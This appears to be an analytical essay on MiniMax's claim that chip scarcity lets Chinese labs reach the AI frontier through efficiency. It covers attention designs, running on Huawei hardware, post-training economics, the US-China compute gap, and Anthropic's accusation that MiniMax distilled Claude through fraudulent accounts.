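Yan thinks Chinese labs can reach the frontier with fewer chips, and he gave his fullest argument for this on *Invest in Progress* in autumn 2026. He says compute is always a constraint, especially for a Chinese AI company. MiniMax had to get more out of each chip, and in 字母榜's Chinese version of the interview he says this made its staff better engineers and researchers. Better engineering lowers the cost of inference, and the savings pay for more post-training. Yan thinks this may one day give MiniMax "the largest post-training system", in the wording of Scottish Mortgage's list of topics, and take it to the frontier.

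He made the point more strongly on 6 December. 凤凰网科技 quotes him as saying that extreme efficiency was a precondition for continuing to push the frontier forward, not only a way to save money.

Cheap inference allows more practice as a matter of arithmetic, but it is harder to show that scarcity produces good engineering. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, partly agreed with Yan at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that labs short of chips have to design their algorithms and infrastructure together, while rich labs have little incentive to, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). But the big American labs serve far more users, so a 10% saving on inference is worth much more to them in dollars. Yan himself also had plenty of chips when he started in deep learning, using a third of Baidu's GPUs.

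Scarcity has also slowed MiniMax. Yan told Burns that his 500-person company keeps its models and infrastructure as simple as possible, and builds the infrastructure itself even when this delays products. In December he said it had rebuilt about 80% of that infrastructure over the past year, including its storage and the isolated computing environments ("sandboxes") in which agents practise. A richer lab might have been able to do that work without delaying anything else.

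### Running on any chip

Yan told Burns that MiniMax designs its models to perform well on any chip. MiniMax lists this first among M4's design principles because it lets the company pool processors from different makers. M4 runs on Nvidia's hardware, Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip business.

The main difficulty with the Chinese chips was memory. As a model generates text, it stores data about all the earlier text, called the KV cache, in a small amount of very fast memory beside the processor. A long task can fill that memory, which reduces the number of users the processor can serve at once. MiniMax says M4 needs a quarter as much cache per token as the previous version. It also moves most of the cache onto ordinary solid-state drives. While one layer of the model is working, the system predicts which parts of the cache the next layer will need and fetches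 them, so that the slower drives don't delay it.

MiniMax claims that M4 on a Huawei 950DT produces three times as much text per chip as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's GB300, when each user gets 100 tokens a second. The Huawei chip has half the fast memory of the GB300 and 13% of its computing power. But the comparison changes both the model and the chip, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better. M4 might well run even faster on a GB300, and American labs could then benefit from M4's design too.

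The result does help Yan in another way. Generating text one token at a time depends heavily on memory, while pretraining depends more on raw computing power, where the Huawei chip is furthest behind. Post-training involves generating a lot of text, so it makes sense for a lab with weaker chips to focus on it.

Yan talks much more about scarcity than about the American rules that cause part of it. In 字母榜's and 汤's accounts of the podcast, he neither attacks nor defends export controls. He expects differences in compute, capital and access to chips to keep shaping the two countries' technology, and he doubts their paths will converge. Liang was blunter in 2024, when he said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. MiniMax is short of money as well as chips. The US$619 million it raised in its listing would not buy a frontier lab's computing power even if Washington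 dropped every export control.

It is also unclear how short of chips MiniMax has been. The traces of Blackwell chips in its published weights suggest that it had access to some very good chips. According to Chen, Yan described the company in December as one of China's leading operators of computing power. MiniMax could still have far less computing power than OpenAI, but it is a less clear example of what a lab can do with very little.

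### How the models save computing

MiniMax's language models save computation in two ways. The more settled one is *mixture-of-experts*, which DeepSeek and most other leading Chinese labs also use. The model contains many smaller networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can store a lot of knowledge without using all of it every time. MiniMax-01 used about 10% of its parameters for each token, and M4 uses 2.4%.

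The other saving is in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. In full attention, the model compares every new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *Linear attention* instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. The summary can lose details, so MiniMax-01 used one layer of full attention for every seven linear ones.

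M1, the reasoning model that MiniMax built on top of MiniMax-01 in June 2025, was the first big test of whether linear attention made reinforcement learning cheaper. Reasoning models write very long answers, and linear attention saves the most computing on long text. MiniMax estimated that M1 needed about a quarter as much computing as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. It said the reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for China that Washington barred from export there in October 2023. Renting the chips cost $534,700, or about $2 per chip per hour.

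Fortune's *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model* compared that figure with estimates of more than $100 million for training an OpenAI model and called M1 nearly 200 times cheaper. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because MiniMax's figure covers only the reinforcement learning. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the training of the underlying 456-billion-parameter model. The figure is still good evidence for Yan's narrower point that a small lab could afford a serious round of reinforcement learning.

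Four months later, MiniMax dropped linear attention. Its engineers explained that the mixed design had matched full attention on the usual tests in smaller experiments, but that larger models with this design were worse at multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also immature, so much of the theoretical saving was lost in practice. M2 went back to full attention and reduced computing by being a small model instead.

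| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 46 billion | Seven linear layers to one full |
| M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion | Full |
| M3 | Mid-2026 | 428 billion | 23 billion | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Sparse in all 68 layers |

M3 introduced *sparse attention*, which keeps the original text but processes only parts of it. A small component uses little compute to score blocks of earlier text for relevance, and the main attention then processes only the highest-scoring blocks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested this on a model with 109 billion parameters. With a million tokens of text, the method cut the attention compute per token by a factor of 28.4. It matched full attention on most tests but was somewhat worse at finding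 things in very long texts.

That factor applies only to attention. If attention were four-fifths of the total computation at that length, the total would fall by a factor of about 4.4. The reduction would be much smaller for short texts.

So the chip shortage pushed MiniMax to try unusual designs, but one of them had a flaw that the company's engineers found only at a larger scale. A lab with more compute could have run the larger experiment sooner.

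### Ten times the practice

Suppose MiniMax can run a practice attempt for a tenth of what it costs an American lab, but the American lab has twenty times the budget. The amounts here are invented:

| | MiniMax | American lab | American lab using MiniMax's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cost per attempt | 10 cents | $1 | 10 cents |
| Attempts | 100 million | 200 million | 2 billion |

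MiniMax gets ten times as much practice per dollar as its rival but only half as much in total, because the rival spends twenty times as much. If the rival copies the method, it gets twenty times as much practice as MiniMax. Efficiency alone can give MiniMax the largest post-training system only if its cost advantage is bigger than its rivals' budget advantage and rivals can't copy its method.

MiniMax will find it hard to keep its lead in cost, because it publishes much of what it learns. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* says the recipe should transfer to most current open models "with little modification". Methods already spread quickly among Chinese labs. For example, Alibaba trains its own version of sparse attention in the same two stages as DeepSeek's, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). American labs can read these papers too, and they don't have to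 publish their own improvements. MiniMax's private training systems should still protect part of its lead.

The tenfold advantage may also be overstated. The "tenth of the cost" in the December 2025 estimate could refer to what customers pay, and American prices may include a larger profit margin. A cheap attempt by a weaker model may also be less informative than an expensive one by a stronger model.

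Still, this calculation is better for Yan than it looks, because extra practice usually brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of practice improved a model by the same amount, a rival with twenty times as much practice would be 4.3 doublings ahead, and one with twice as much would be one doubling ahead. Cheap inference could then keep a small lab close behind the frontier, even if the lab never took the lead.

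M4 is the best evidence that something like this is happening. In MiniMax's published results, it came first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 scores, though Caixin notes that it remains behind the top closed models from abroad. *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a review by 爱范儿, a Chinese technology outlet with early access, found it level with GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at writing code for web pages and 3D scenes. The reviewers thought it was weaker at modelling people, particularly faces. MiniMax reached this point having barely begun the large-scale reinforcement learning that Yan is counting on.

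But M4 is also twelve times the size of M2. 每经网's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026) reported in August that MiniMax planned to expand its next model to about 3 trillion parameters and do more reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement must come from using a much bigger model, as the American labs did. Efficiency probably made that feasible, but M4 doesn't show that a lab can reach the frontier without scaling up.

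### Will a few companies control AI?

In his July 2025 keynote, Yan claimed more broadly that no company would monopolise AI. He gave three reasons, according to MiniMax's transcript. First, companies train models towards different goals, such as reliability or imagination, so different models will coexist. Second, advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, making it harder for any one to dominate. Third, open models are quickly catching up with closed ones.

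The first two reasons are weak. Two or three companies could offer models with very different personalities and still control the market, and a team of specialised agents may all run on one company's models. Open models are a better reason because anyone can run them and no company can take them back, though somebody has to keep paying to train new ones.

Yan also argued that the gap between companies with a lot of compute and those with less was narrowing. He said models had hardly grown in a year and a half because users won't put up with slow ones. Labs were spending the extra compute on research instead, and good research also depends on ideas, experiment design and strong teams.

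This argument now looks weak. MiniMax's largest language model is six times the size it was when Yan spoke, and in December 2026 he said that Chinese models had fallen behind partly because they were too small. Compute also doesn't necessarily matter less when labs spend it on research. If good ideas are hard to recognise in advance, a lab that can test a hundred ideas has a large advantage over one that can test five.

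Yan has since suggested that he hopes for this outcome as well as expecting it. He told Burns that AGI was too important to belong to any single company, country or organisation.

### The American advantage in compute

At the Beijing conference, Lin estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China overall. He was more worried about how each side used it. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "we are stretched thin" (translation from Bloomberg, quoted in Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’*, 2026). Just serving customers used most of Alibaba's resources, he said.

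Lin's complaint is awkward for Yan because Alibaba is far richer than MiniMax and runs China's largest cloud business. It also points to a tension in Yan's plan, since chips serving paying customers can't train the next model at the same time. MiniMax's rapid sales growth therefore worsens its chip shortage until it can buy or rent more, and the American rule of November 2026 makes renting abroad harder.

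American AI also received 23 times as much private investment as Chinese AI in 2025, US$285.9 billion compared with US$12.4 billion, according to the Stanford figures that 汤 cites. The ratio probably overstates the difference in total spending, because it excludes Chinese government funds and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits, although it also excludes what Google and Microsoft spend from theirs. The comparison is still relevant to a start-up like MiniMax, which depends on outside investors.

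Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has forecast that compute will become more concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking most new compute by 2028. If he is right, a constant cost advantage will be worth less each year, and MiniMax will have to keep finding new savings to avoid falling further behind.

The strongest argument for Yan's view is that Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite these disadvantages. If capability rose in proportion to spending, they would be much further behind.

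### Did MiniMax learn from Claude?

A less flattering explanation for part of that is *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. Labs routinely do this with their own models. MiniMax, for example, made M4 partly by training 28 specialist models and merging their skills into one. Distilling a competitor's model lets a lab skip some of the expensive trial and error that went into it, but usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

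In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this to its Claude models on a large scale. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding and using software tools, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

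Anthropic argued that the quick progress of these labs did not show that export controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, since it competes with MiniMax and has long campaigned for tighter controls. But it can see its own traffic, and its accusation is unusually specific.

Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was too small to have made much difference to its models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are harder to dismiss. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 65 billion tokens. That is far less than the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but it is a lot for post-training, which is where Yan says MiniMax's advantage will come from.

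Distillation can't explain all of Chinese labs' progress. It doesn't produce a new attention mechanism or make a model run well on Huawei's chips, and a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to turn another model's examples into reliable skills. Distillation does make it cheaper to follow than to lead, but it would help MiniMax much less if the company caught up, because there would be no better model to copy.

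Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, made a similar distinction at the Beijing conference. He said that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can reproduce it quickly and often improve on it with very few GPUs. He was less sure that they would take the risks needed to find the next method. He still thought there was quite a high chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years, especially if China could make its own advanced chip-making machines. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that "already very optimistic", though Business Today, citing Bloomberg, gives his estimate as less than 20%.
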